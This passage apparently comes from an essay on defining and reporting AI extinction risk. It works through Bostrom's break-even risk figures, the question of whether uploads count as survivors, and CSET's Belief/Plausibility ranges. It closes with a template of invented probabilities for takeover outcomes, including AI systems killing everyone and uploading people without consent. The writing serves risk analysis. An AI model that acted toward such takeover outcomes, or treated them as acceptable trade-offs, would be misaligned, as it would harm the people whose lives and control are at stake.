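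This comes to 69% if 1% of the links lapse each year, and 44% if 3% lapse. The same formula describes someone who simply cares less about more distant years, and 3% is Bostrom's medium rate for that kind of impatience. This weighting is crude, for the reasons Parfit gave against treating half the usual links as half as good as survival. Still, a theory of personal identity can more than halve the break-even risk without changing anyone's forecast of what AI will do.

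| What the extra years are worth to you | Break-even risk with 1,400 years |
|---|---|
| all of them are yours | 97% |
| 30% chance that years as an upload are yours | 91% |
| 10% chance that years as an upload are yours | 77% |
| links to your present self lapse at 1% a year | 69% |
| links to your present self lapse at 3% a year | 44% |

The numbers also depend on how the risk is defined. Bostrom's 97% is for human extinction, and he adds that the highest tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence could plausibly be 100%, since some people might survive it. If half of humanity survived a certain takeover, the survivors would need to live more than 80 more years on average for the average across everyone to exceed the 40 years expected without superintelligence. If they lived another 1,400 years, that average would be 700, but if they lived only another 40, it would be 20. If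 all the survivors were uploads, none of their years would count under the biological rule.

Bostrom notes that the risk could also mean the expected share of people who die. The model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, since both give people alive today the same average number of years left. But if 97% of eight billion people died, the 240 million survivors could have children and rebuild, whereas a 97% chance that everyone dies would probably leave no survivors. The model leaves out this difference because Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist.

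He also acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and his later models give less weight to each additional year. In a foreword to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises against fixating on the specific numbers. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

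### Do the differences change what anyone should do?

Greenblatt doubts that it matters much for most people's decisions whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people, or whether extinction would be 10% or 90% likely. Even if nobody died, humans would lose power and the future would probably be much worse. Christiano's estimates fit this argument, since he thought a ruined future was more than twice as likely as most humans dying. Anyone who shares those estimates has strong reasons to prevent a takeover, whether or not they count uploads as survivors.

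A forum user called jackva made a related objection to the 2025 debate, arguing that few projects predictably reduce extinction risk without also affecting other risks. In jackva's view, settling the question would therefore have little practical benefit, and debating it in public could make the participants seem out of touch.

The objection is convincing for work that makes a takeover less likely. In the invented example, halving the chance of a takeover halves the extinction risk from takeovers under every rule. The risk falls from 5% to 2.5% under the consent rule, from 4% to 2% under the continuity rule, and from 9.5% to 4.75% under the biological rule. Someone comparing two ways of preventing takeovers would rank them in the same order under all three rules.

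It is much less convincing when an estimate includes things people choose. Compare halving the chance of a takeover with a ban that stops everyone from choosing to upload in worlds without one:

| Extinction risk | Consent rule | Biological rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither policy | 5% | 17.5% |
| Half the chance of a takeover | 2.5% | 13.75% |
| Ban on uploading without a takeover | 5% | 9.5% |

The ban reduces extinction risk by 8 percentage points under the biological rule, more than twice as much as halving the chance of a takeover, but under the consent rule it doesn't reduce the risk and only stops people from doing what they want. A funder who saw only "17.5% chance of extinction" could fund the ban believing that it protected people from AI.

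The choice between estimating extinction and estimating expected deaths can also affect priorities. Greenblatt points out that some measures might not prevent a takeover in the long run but could reduce deaths from earlier failed attempts. If such a measure saved a billion people in a world where others would have survived anyway, the probability of extinction wouldn't change.

### A template for reporting the categories separately

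Forecasters can avoid most of these problems by giving a probability for each outcome and letting readers decide which ones to call extinction. They can also give a range. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. CSET suggests calling the lower and upper figures Belief and Plausibility, and using them to deal with ignorance about AI. The same approach works for disagreements about what counts as extinction. In the invented example, the chance of extinction is 4% if an outcome must count under all three rules and 17.5% if it must count under at least one.

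Forecasters should first state the period, any requirement about causes, and whether the forecast assumes a takeover. The figures below are for the next 300 years, with no requirement about causes. A dash marks categories that the example leaves out.

| Who remains | Probability |
|---|---|
| Takeover: nobody, because AI systems killed everyone | 4% |
| Takeover: only uploads who reject being uploaded | 1% |
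| Takeover: only uploads who gave informed consent | 4.5% |
| Takeover: people in living bodies | 10.5% |
| No takeover: only uploads, by choice | 8% |
| No takeover: people in living bodies | 72% |
| Only radically altered descendants | – |
| Only AI systems, with the chance that they are conscious | – |
| Nobody, because everyone made an informed decision to stop | – |

A second list should cover what happens to individuals, since the probability of extinction leaves out most deaths. These figures are for every 100 people alive at the time of a takeover:

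| What happens to them | Expected number |
|---|---|
| AI systems kill them | 46 |
| Uploaded without consent, and would reject it on reflection | 5 |
| Uploaded without consent, but would accept it on reflection | – |
| Uploaded with informed consent | 15 |
| Scanned and stored, but never run | – |
| Radically altered without consent | – |
| Radically altered with informed consent | – |
| Made an informed decision to stop | – |
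| Still in living bodies, without radical changes | 34 |
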